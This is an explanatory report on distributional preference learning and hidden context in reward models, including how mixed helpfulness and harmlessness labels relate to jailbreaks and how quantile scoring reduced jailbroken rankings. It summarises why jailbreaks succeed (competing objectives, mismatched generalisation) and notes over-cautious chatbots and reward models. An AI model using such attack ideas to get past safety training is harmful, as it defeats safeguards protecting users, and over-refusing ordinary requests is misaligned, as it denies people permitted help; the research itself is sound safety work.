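# Helpfulness versus harmlessness as hidden context: the reward-model experiments of Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors, and their risk-averse scoring against jailbreaks

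## What conflict did the experiments study, and how was it put into the data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements. Annotators read a prompt and two candidate responses and choose the one they think is better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a language model modified to give any response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. That single score has to cover everything the developers want, which usually includes helping the person asking and not helping anyone do harm. These aims favour the same response to a question about cooking but opposite responses to a question about robbing a bank.

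Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when some of its training choices reflect helpfulness, others reflect harmlessness, and the data doesn't label which is which. Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw of UC Berkeley are equal first authors, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT is their co-author. They released the paper in December 2023 and presented it at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The paper analyzes in theory what standard training does with such mixed choices. For the experiments, the researchers trained reward models to output a distribution of scores instead of a single one, a method called distributional preference learning (DPL), and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

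### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If response a has score u(a) and response b has score u(b), an annotator chooses a with probability

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula allows for inconsistent annotators, but only as noise around a single true score. If people split evenly between two responses, the fitted scores are equal.

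An even split in annotators' choices can also come from hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model. Their opening example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. The reward model receives the responses and the choices but not the incomes. In the paper, the true score u(a, z) depends on the response a and a hidden variable z, and the training data show only how often a beats another response b, averaged over all values of z. A response that everybody finds mediocre can therefore produce the same data as one that half the annotators love and half detest.

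According to the paper's first theorem, standard training on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate over the alternatives. This happens because, at the best-fitting scores, each response's total wins predicted by the formula equal its actual wins, apart from a correction if developers penalise extreme scores. A response with more wins must therefore get a higher score.

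A prompt might ask how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door and receive three responses: a full answer, a vague warning and a refusal. Annotators judging helpfulness rank them in that order, and annotators judging harmlessness rank them in reverse. If a share h of the labels reflects helpfulness and the rest reflect harmlessness, the full answer's average win rate against the other two is h and the refusal's is 1 − h. The warning beats the refusal at rate h and the full answer at rate 1 − h, so its average is always one half. The reward model therefore ranks the full answer first and the refusal last when h is above one half, and reverses the order when h is below it.

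This calculation does not depend on how bad the full answer is. Suppose the harmlessness judges value it at −100 and the helpfulness judges value it at 2. At h = 0.6 its average value is about −39, yet it still wins 60% of its comparisons and comes first. Comparisons record which response won but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using comparisons alone can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited data. Borda count also differs from majority rule. In one of their constructed cases, response a beats both b and c with 60% of the judgements, but b beats c with 90%. Response b then has the highest average win rate and comes first, although most judgements favour a over b.

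The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give any response any score. A neural network trained on two responses per prompt meets these conditions only loosely, so the theorem predicts a tendency better than it predicts a particular ranking.

### Anthropic's two sets of labels

The researchers took their mixed labels from HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. In two separate tasks, crowdworkers held conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness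 task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the harmlessness label reverses the worker's choice. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

Having workers pick the worse response let them push the models as far as they would go, but it also meant that conversations grew more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues later advised others to have workers pick the better response instead. Models trained on the dataset learned what to avoid but got little guidance on what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Early chatbots from the project recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, as one might expect if a bare refusal is enough to earn a high harmlessness score.

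In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 responses that had been preferred as more harmless, a tenth of such responses in the dataset. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, by repeating the question, producing nonsense or not understanding. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues classified the responses themselves, so the exact shares depend on what they counted as acceptable, but another reader would have to disagree with them very often for good refusals to be common.

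The labels are still correct, because a reward model learns from differences between responses, and the less harmful of two harmful responses is still better on harmlessness. But the harmlessness data contain few comparisons in which a clear, reasoned refusal wins and many in which a broken or evasive reply does. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models may learn to optimise for failure. If a reward model trained on these data scores a refusal above a harmful answer, it may have learned little more than to give the harmful answer a lower score.

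### Why the researchers relabelled half the data

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels, the conflict hardly showed, because the type of prompt usually indicated which objective applied. The helpfulness data contained mostly ordinary questions and requests, while the harmlessness data contained mostly attempts to elicit something harmful. Reward models trained on both learned to recognise the type of prompt and to score responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and all other responses by helpfulness. The original workers had seldom judged responses to a request for a robbery plan by helpfulness, so few labels contradicted one another.

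Bai and colleagues had already suspected that reward models trained on the mixture might first classify the data and then score it accordingly, and some of their results were consistent with this. A model trained on one objective alone did far worse than chance on the other, but large models trained on a mixture did well on both. Harmful prompts were also easy to tell from ordinary ones. A detector that used a language model's internal activations and only ten examples of harmful prompts reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means that, given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, it would pick out the harmful one about 94% of the time.

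To remove the clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled a random half of the dataset for the opposite objective. A pair of responses to a harmful request could now be labelled for helpfulness, and a pair of responses to a cooking question for harmlessness. Instead of human annotators, they used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with instructions based on those Anthropic gave its workers. The model explained its reasoning and chose a response. For harmlessness, it chose the more harmful one, and the researchers reversed its choice. The paper's main text presents HH-RLHF as a real-world dataset with two objectives, and the relabelling appears only in an appendix. The researchers therefore partly created the conflict in the combined data, as this report calls the mixture of both kinds of label.

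The relabelling also explains a discrepancy in the numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe half of the comparisons as labelled for helpfulness, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues put the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF at around 73%. Anthropic gathered the data in three rounds with very different proportions, as the counts from Bai and colleagues show:

| Round | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Share for helpfulness |
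|---|---|---|---|
| Base (initial model) | 44,000 | 42,000 | 51% |
| Rejection sampling (best of several responses) | 52,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| Online (models already trained with RLHF) | 22,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All rounds | 118,000 | 44,000 | 73% |

If helpfulness labels start at a share s, switching a random half of the data keeps s/2 and adds (1 − s)/2 from the harmlessness side, which sums to one half for any s. The labels therefore come out even whichever rounds the researchers used. But with all three rounds included, nearly three quarters of the prompts would still be ordinary requests, on which the two objectives conflict less.

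The dataset sizes suggest that the relabelled data came only from the base round. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) reused the data in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* and divided 82,518 comparisons among training, validation and test sets. That is close to the 86,000 in the base round and about half of the full 162,000. However, they could have used only part of a larger release.

An even split puts h at one half, where the order in the lock-picking example flips. With perfectly consistent judges, all three responses would tie. Real judges are inconsistent, so the ranking follows the objective with the more consistent labels. If 80% of helpfulness labels favoured the full answer over the refusal and 70% of harmlessness labels favoured the refusal, the full answer would win 55% of the comparisons between them.

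### Is a constructed conflict a fair test?

Outside HH-RLHF, the prompt may not reveal what an annotator had in mind. Two people can interpret the same instructions differently, one rewarding caution and the other directness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that nobody may have recorded the difference. Relabelling the data to create the conflict imitates this situation. It also lets the experimenters check their results, because they know the data contains two objectives and in what proportion.

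Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a further reason, from causal inference. In the original data, the objective is a confounder because it influenced both the prompts people wrote and the responses they chose. Separating those influences requires overlap, meaning that people have applied each objective to each kind of prompt, and the original data have almost none. To test how much overlap matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of training examples in which objective and prompt type matched, from 100% (the original HH-RLHF) down to 50% (where the prompt type does not help predict the objective). Their reward models, unlike those in the 2023 experiments, received the objective as an input.

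With full matching, three model designs chose correctly on 64 to 68% of test pairs whose objective matched the prompt type, but on only 53 to 55% of mismatched pairs, where chance would give 50%. With 50% matching, accuracy on the mismatched pairs rose to between 60 and 64%. A reward model trained on the original labels therefore learns very little about which response to a harmful request is more helpful, even when helpfulness is the stated objective. Relabelling adds these judgements to the training data.

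The same causal argument suggests, though, that the relabelled data are less typical. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect confounding wherever users write the prompts and then judge the responses. A medical expert, for example, asks specialised questions and tends to prefer detailed, technical answers. The prompt then carries information about the judge, which a reward model can use, as the first models trained on HH-RLHF did. Complete independence between prompt and objective is an extreme case and probably rare.

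GPT-3.5's labels may also be unreliable. To check them, Siththaranjan and colleagues had it label comparisons for the same objective as the original worker, and the two agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues found about the same level of agreement, which they called poor, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so GPT-3.5 was roughly as good a substitute for the worker as another person, though that is a low standard. If worker and model made mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about three times in four.

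The check also covers only the judgements for which human labels existed, so it gives little evidence of how well GPT-3.5 rates the helpfulness of replies to harmful requests, the ratings that create the conflict. GPT-3.5's instructions may also have blurred the two objectives, because they include "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses in their list of harmful behaviour.

Because only the mismatched half was relabelled, the combined data contain a second piece of hidden context, which is who did the labelling. Crowdworkers judged the comparisons where objective and prompt type match, and GPT-3.5 judged the rest. Any difference in preferences or reliability between crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 therefore coincides exactly with the difference the experiments were meant to isolate. Having GPT-3.5 label the matched half too would have separated the two differences.

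## How does a reward model that outputs a distribution detect the conflict?

A distribution of scores might distinguish a mediocre response from a divisive one, which a single score can't do. In distributional preference learning (DPL), Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the distribution to match how the true score u(a, z) varies with the hidden variable z. A mediocre response should therefore get a narrow distribution, and a divisive response a wide one.

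The researchers built all their reward models from Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has one output for standard training, two for mean-and-variance DPL or ten for categorical DPL. They trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Apart from the number of outputs, the variants differ only in their loss, the quantity that training minimises.

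### How comparisons produce a spread

Mean-and-variance DPL describes each response's possible scores with a normal distribution. One output is the mean, μ. The other passes through the function log(1 + exp(x)), which is always positive, and becomes the standard deviation, σ. To predict whether an annotator will choose response a over response b, the method imagines drawing one score from each distribution and asks how often a's is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μa − μb and variance σa² + σb². The predicted probability that a wins is therefore

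Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the annotator did choose a, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a hesitant one.

Suppose a's mean is two points above b's. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. Raising a's standard deviation to 5 lowers the prediction to 65%. This adds about 0.35 to the loss when a wins and subtracts about 1.5 when b wins, so the wider distribution lowers the average loss if b wins more than roughly 19% of such comparisons.

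Comparisons between just two responses can't distinguish a wide spread of scores from nearly equal scores, because two responses with equal means each win half the time whatever their spreads. The evidence has to come from comparisons with other responses. A mediocre response nearly always beats a clearly worse one and loses to a clearly better one. A response that half the annotators love and half detest wins about half the time against both, and only a wide distribution fits those results. But HH-RLHF has just two responses per prompt, so no response is compared with several others. The network has to learn from many different prompts which kinds of response win and lose inconsistently.

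Categorical DPL drops the bell shape. Its ten outputs become probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, which lets the model put half the probability at each end. A normal distribution can only represent that case as one broad hump. For a comparison that a won, the loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j),

where w(i, j) is 1 if score uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The sum covers all 100 pairs of scores. If a has half its probability on 0 and half on 1, while b has everything on a score in the middle, a wins in one of the two possible cases and the predicted probability is 50%.

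The researchers found that categorical training was more stable with a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the ten scores. They gave the bonus a weight of 0.1. The bonus favours wide distributions whether or not annotators disagree, so the width of a categorical distribution partly depends on it.

### What the spread includes

A reward model's scores can also be uncertain because its training data contain few similar examples. Developers can estimate that uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. More data reduces those differences, but it should not remove the spread in DPL's distributions. If 60% of annotators value a response at 10 and 40% value it at 0, a million more labels will make the estimate of that split more precise without narrowing the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that DPL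 does not aim to capture uncertainty from limited data. A narrow distribution therefore doesn't show that the training data covered similar responses well. On an unfamiliar prompt, the network still outputs some value of σ, and the loss does not force that value to be large.

The spread does include ordinary inconsistency. In the paper's formal model, the hidden variable settles every choice, so a tired annotator's slip counts as hidden context just as a different objective does. A developer would want to tell them apart, since slips call for more labels and a clash of objectives calls for a decision. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analysed when that is possible. Three quite different situations produce the same even split on a pair of responses:

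- every annotator chooses at random each time;
- half always prefer one response and half always prefer the other;
- everyone considers the responses tied, but the form demands a choice.

One anonymous label per annotator isn't enough to distinguish these situations, however many annotators take part. Asking the same people again would reveal lasting disagreement, because each would repeat their own choice and still contradict the others. Letting people decline to choose would reveal ties. DPL works with anonymous forced choices, so it can distinguish the situations better only by combining evidence across responses and making assumptions about the shape of the scores.

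Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem where they knew the hidden variable. The options were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's true score was a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made it either 2a or 0, so the average was still a. Standard training produced scores that closely followed Borda count, which on this problem rises to 0.9 just below the threshold, drops to 0.45 at it and reaches only 0.55 at the top of the range. The options with the highest average value therefore rank well below many worse ones. Both DPL variants gave high variance to the options above 0.8, where the score depended on the coin toss. The test shows that the method can find hidden context when every option is compared with many others, which is much easier than finding it with only two responses per prompt.

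### Measuring the conflict in a whole dataset

To summarise the effect of hidden context in one number, the researchers adapted r² from regression, where it is the share of variation in an outcome that the recorded variables explain. For DPL they define it as

r² = Var[mean] / (Var[mean] + average variance).

Var[mean] measures how much the mean scores differ from one response to another. The average variance measures how widely the scores for a single response spread, on average. If the means have a variance of 1.0 and the average variance is 0.89, r² is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.89), or 0.53. The visible text then accounts for 53% of the variation and hidden context for the other 47%. Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves r² unchanged, which is useful because comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores.

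A clash of objectives lowers r² by bringing the mean scores of different responses closer together and by widening the spread of scores within each response. Suppose annotators judging helpfulness value a full answer at 10 and a refusal at 0, while those judging harmlessness do the opposite. A model trained perfectly on helpfulness alone would give means of 10 and 0 with no spread, so r² would be 1. In an even mixture, both means are 5 and all the variation lies within each response, so r² is 0. Real datasets fall between these extremes because many prompts are harmless and all labels are noisy.

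The table lists the six values that Siththaranjan and colleagues obtained and the average variance each implies when the variance of the means is set to 1.

| Training data | Mean-and-variance r² | Implied average variance | Categorical r² | Implied average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 1.44 |

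Both variants give the combined data the lowest r², as expected if the method detects the conflict. The drop is large in the mean-and-variance model, where the spread of scores within each response, relative to the differences between responses, is about three times as great for the combined data as for harmlessness alone and seven times as great as for helpfulness alone.

The categorical results are less clear-cut, because r² falls almost as much from helpfulness to harmlessness (0.10) as from harmlessness to the mixture (0.12). Harmlessness labels may contain more hidden context than helpfulness labels, since Anthropic let workers decide what counted as harmful. The single-objective models also went through their data twice and the combined models once, to keep the number of training steps similar. A second pass can raise r² by fitting individual labels more closely, although that is unlikely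 to explain a fall from 0.89 to 0.53.

No fixed value of r² indicates a conflict. Categorical DPL gives 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value that mean-and-variance DPL gives for the combined data. The entropy bonus probably contributes to the lower categorical values. The researchers could recognise the combined data's 0.53 as low only because they had also trained separate models on each objective, which required the labels that are supposed to be hidden. A developer with only the combined data can't make that comparison, but could compare r² between parts of the data that differ in something on record, such as the date or the instructions given to annotators.

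### Why drawing the two scores separately can hide a spread

DPL's loss draws the scores of the two responses independently, although in practice one annotator judges both by the same objective, and the paper's definition of hidden context uses the same z in both scores.

Suppose two responses both explain how to rob a bank, and response B also insults the user. Annotators judging helpfulness value A at 11 and B at 10. Annotators judging harmlessness value A at 1 and B at 0. A wins every comparison because neither group likes the insult. If the two values are drawn independently, however, there are four equally likely combinations, and B wins the one where A is valued at 1 and B at 10. A's predicted win rate is therefore only 75%. With normal distributions that have the same means and variances, it falls to 56%.

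Since A actually wins every time, training pushes the predicted win rate up, and it can do so by shrinking the standard deviations relative to the gap between the means. With a gap of one point, predicting a 99% win rate requires standard deviations of about 0.3 each, when the true ones are 5. Both responses would then look uncontroversial, although each scores very differently under the two objectives.

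L. L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives a formula that avoids this error. It calculates the variance of the difference between two scores as σa² + σb² − 2rσaσb, where r is the correlation between the two scores within a single judgement. In the robbery example r is 1, so the variance is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0 and the formula correctly predicts that A always wins. DPL's mean-and-variance loss in effect sets r to 0 for every pair.

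The damage depends on which responses are compared. Suppose a full answer is worth 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal is worth 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, and 60% of labels reflect helpfulness. The full answer then wins 60% of the time. Independent draws put it ahead in 36% of cases, behind in 16% and level in 48%. Since the categorical loss counts a tie as half a win, the prediction is also 60%, so training on such comparisons doesn't push the model to change the spread of its scores. These comparisons may be scarce in the harmlessness data, where Chehbouni and colleagues found few clear refusals among the preferred responses and many harmful ones that were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The damage was smaller in the artificial test. The scores of options above 0.8 also rise and fall together there, but most of the other options have no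 spread, and independent draws are correct for comparisons with those.

More pairwise data would not reveal the right correlation. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when scores are normally distributed, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. For example, if all the means are equal, each response in a pair wins half the time, whatever the correlations are. Asking annotators to choose the best of three responses supplies the missing information, except about shifts that affect every response's score equally.

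Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved a related limit for populations made up of different types of user. No M-estimator, a class that covers most methods of learning by minimising a loss, can reliably recover from anonymous comparisons how much score differences vary between types. Pairs of labels known to come from the same person are enough to overcome this limit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds coarse ratings of individual responses, such as good, normal or bad, to determine the means and variances of a Gaussian model. All these remedies use information that HH-RLHF's single choices leave out, so the spread that DPL finds in the combined data depends partly on its assumptions.

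### Finding the responses that divide people

In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI posted online in December 2023, Hadfield-Menell called detecting hidden context "kind of the main utility" of the method. He said high variance should prompt developers to look at their data more carefully and perhaps record more of the context. To do this, they need to know which responses are divisive, but r² describes only a dataset as a whole.

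Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this kind of detection on disagreements between real annotators in two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. A model flagged a pair as divided when the mean scores of the two responses were close compared with the standard deviations. The table shows the AUROC for this task, where 0.5 is chance, and how often the model gave the higher score to the response an annotator preferred.

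| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority choices | 0.458 | 0.663 | 0.482 | 0.683 |
| Mean-and-variance with DPL's loss | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance version | 0.615 | 0.664 | 0.582 | 0.684 |
| Classifier trained on individual 1–5 ratings | – | – | 0.648 | 0.659 |

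Training with DPL's loss was better than standard training at finding divided pairs, which supports the basic idea, but it was only slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues' version instead models the correlation between the scores, using the share of annotators who called a pair tied, and learns from graded labels that distinguish ties, slight preferences and strong ones. Because it makes both changes at once, the results don't show how much the independence assumption contributed to DPL's weak performance. On HelpSteer2 the two versions differ by 0.009 in AUROC, well within sampling error for 500 pairs.

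The low accuracy of the DPL-style model is harder to explain. In the 2023 experiments, mean-and-variance DPL made the same independence assumption and judged helpfulness about as well as standard training did, so the new data or training settings must also have mattered. For instance, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate about 17 times higher. Their annotators' disagreements were also of a different kind, mostly over matters such as length and format. Whether to comply or refuse was a factor in only about 5% of the disagreements the researchers examined by hand. A clash between helpfulness and harmlessness could be easier to detect, because the two objectives often favor opposite responses.

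More flexible distributions also seem to reflect disagreement among human annotators. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict a score distribution with several peaks for a response, and it did so more often where they disagreed more strongly.

Zhang and colleagues used their classifier much as Hadfield-Menell had suggested. They ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, by how divisive the classifier rated five leading chatbots' responses, and read the top 50. For 21 of those prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused. But they had trained the classifier on individual ratings of each response, and HH-RLHF contains only choices between pairs.

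## Did risk-averse scoring make the reward model prefer jailbroken answers less often?

Developers using a DPL model can rank responses by the mean of each one's score distribution or, more cautiously, by a value near its lower end. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the 0.01-quantile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below, and checked whether it led their reward models to rank refusals above jailbroken answers. The reward models scored responses that other researchers had already collected, not new chatbot output, so the results concern how reward models rank existing text.

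### Why jailbreaks work

The responses came from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would go against the first two goals. The other is mismatched generalisation. A chatbot's general training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so an attacker can put a harmful request in a form that the chatbot understands but never learned to refuse.

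When Wei and colleagues changed or reversed the part of an attack meant to create the conflict, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Their attacks based on the two ideas worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried. The ideas are clearly useful for designing attacks, but that doesn't show that they explain jailbreaks in general. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

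Of the causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues propose, only competing objectives has an obvious link to hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels accounts for some jailbreaks. The conflict between these two goals is narrower than the one Wei and colleagues describe, which also involves a chatbot's training to predict text, before any reward model is used.

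### The 187 pairs

Wei and colleagues had labelled a chatbot's response to a harmful request "good bot" if it refused, "bad bot" if it gave an on-topic answer, and "unclear" otherwise. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the prompts that got a "good bot" response from either ChatGPT or Claude and a "bad bot" response from the other. This left 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one jailbroken. A reward model's jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the jailbroken response higher.

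A reward model could get a jailbreak rate of zero by always scoring refusals higher, so the researchers also measured helpfulness accuracy. This is the percentage of pairs in the HH-RLHF helpfulness test set in which the model gives the higher score to the response the human annotator chose.

The selection leaves out every attack that fooled both chatbots, and the strongest attacks are probably among those. The two responses in each pair also differ in more than safety, because they come from different companies' chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not report how many pairs had Claude as the one that refused. HH-RLHF consists of responses from Anthropic's early models, so a reward model trained on it might score Claude's writing style higher whatever the content. Such a bias would affect all the reward models to some extent, so comparisons between them are more trustworthy than any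 single rate.

### The results

The table gives the published rates, with the number of pairs that each jailbreak rate implies.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, ranked by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
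| Mean-and-variance DPL, ranked by 0.01-quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, ranked by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, ranked by 0.01-quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone ranked the safe response higher in all but seven pairs, so harmlessness labels are enough to rank nearly all of this test set correctly. It did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Adding helpfulness labels raised accuracy on ordinary requests to 68.2%, but it also raised the jailbreak rate from 3.7% to 25.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The table supports this conclusion well for the reward model's own rankings.

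The result for helpfulness alone fits their account less well. They attribute its high jailbreak rate to jailbroken answers being generally more helpful than refusals, but the helpfulness model preferred the jailbroken answer in 98 pairs and the safe one in 89, which is about what chance would produce. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 supplied most of the relabelled helpfulness judgments for replies to harmful requests. It had gone through safety training itself and may have tended to pick the refusal. In the 89 pairs where the helpfulness model ranked the safe response first, the two objectives probably did not conflict much.

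Both DPL models preferred the jailbroken response more often than the standard model did when they ranked responses by mean reward. Ranking by the 0.01-quantile instead cut this jailbreak rate by about 10 percentage points in the mean-and-variance model and by nearly 19 in the categorical one. Learning a distribution therefore brought no benefit without ranking by the low quantile. About half of the mean-and-variance model's improvement only brought it back to the standard model's rate, while the categorical model ended with roughly half that rate.

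Siththaranjan and colleagues say the gain came without reducing accuracy on ordinary requests. Switching to risk-averse scoring did not change the categorical model's accuracy, but that accuracy was already two points below the standard model's. The mean-and-variance model matched the standard model before the switch and lost two points with it. Replacing the standard model with either risk-averse model would therefore lower accuracy by about two points, or roughly a tenth of the standard model's margin over guessing. That is a modest loss if these test pairs measure it fairly, but they consist mostly of ordinary requests, and an over-cautious reward model would do worst on innocent questions that sound dangerous.

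### How a low quantile can reverse a ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a jailbreak prompt about which tools would cut down a stop sign. The safe response is an apology and a refusal, and the jailbroken one is an article on the subject. The standard model trained on the combined data scored the article higher. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher mean, but with a larger variance, so the article's 0.01-quantile fell below the refusal's.

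For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 0.01-quantile is

μ − 2.33σ.

Suppose a jailbroken answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while the refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The jailbroken answer wins on the mean. Its quantile is 1.0 − 2.33 × 2.0, or about −3.65, and the refusal's is 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.5, or about −0.66, so the refusal wins on the quantile. In general, the refusal comes first when

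μ(jailbroken) − μ(refusal) < 2.33 × (σ(jailbroken) − σ(refusal)).

In the example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about 3.5. The refusal would still score higher with a standard deviation as high as 1.78. At this quantile, adding 0.43 to a response's standard deviation lowers its score by a full point. Milder quantiles would penalize spread less. The 0.1-quantile, for instance, subtracts only 1.28 standard deviations from the mean. The paper has no results for other quantiles, so it is unclear how much the gain depends on choosing such an extreme one.

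The quantile also means something slightly different in the two variants. If half the judges value a response at 10 and half at 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 5. The mean-and-variance model uses a normal distribution, which with those values has a 0.01-quantile of about −6.6, well below any judge's value. Its quantile is best read as the mean minus a penalty for spread. The categorical model can put half its probability on each of the two values, and its 0.01-quantile is then 0, the response's value under the objective it serves worse. That could be why the categorical model gained more, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

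### Does a refusal have the smaller spread?

Risk-averse scoring only helps if jailbroken answers have wider distributions than refusals, and DPL's loss doesn't guarantee that. Judges also disagree about refusals to harmful requests. If the refusal in the example had a standard deviation of 2.0, like the jailbroken answer, its quantile would be about −4.15 and it would lose to the jailbroken answer, because the quantile always gives the same order as the mean when the spreads are equal.

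Even with perfect knowledge of both objectives, risk-averse scoring would not necessarily prefer refusals. If a full answer scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and a refusal scores the reverse, both have a worst case of 0. The refusal has the better worst case only if the harmful answer scores lower on harmlessness than the refusal does on helpfulness. Most people would probably agree that it should, at least for a robbery plan, but the model would have to learn this from other comparisons. For example, it might learn it from helpfulness judges ranking a polite refusal above nonsense and harmlessness judges ranking a robbery plan below almost everything. Ordinary requests in the same data would lower the helpfulness scores of refusals, because declining to answer a cooking question is about as unhelpful as a response can be.

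In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell said that the jailbroken responses had higher variance. The published rates support this for part of the test set. In the mean-and-variance model, switching to the quantile put the refusal ahead in at least 19 pairs, and by the rule above, the jailbroken answer must have had the larger standard deviation in each of them. In the 38 pairs where the jailbroken answer still came first, either its lead on the mean was too large for the difference in standard deviation to overcome, or the refusal's standard deviation was at least as large. The paper shows the two distributions only for the stop-sign pair. Comparing the standard deviations across all 187 pairs would have tested the mechanism directly.

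Even a consistent difference in spread might not come from the clash of objectives. Jailbreak prompts often specify odd formats or personas, and the answers they produce can look unlike anything in HH-RLHF, whereas refusals tend to resemble one another. Because DPL's loss does not control the spread on unfamiliar text, the network could assign wide distributions to strange answers for reasons unrelated to helpfulness or harmlessness. Ranking by a low quantile would then penalise answers for being strange. That might still help against jailbreaks, though not for the reason the researchers give, and an attacker who obtained a harmful answer in plain prose could avoid the penalty.

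The researchers could have checked this, because they had also trained DPL models on helpfulness labels alone, where the two objectives cannot clash. If the clash produces the useful spread, scoring by the 0.01-quantile should help those models much less than the models trained on the combined data. Some other property of jailbroken answers must be responsible if it helps both equally. The paper reports jailbreak rates only for the DPL models trained on the combined data.

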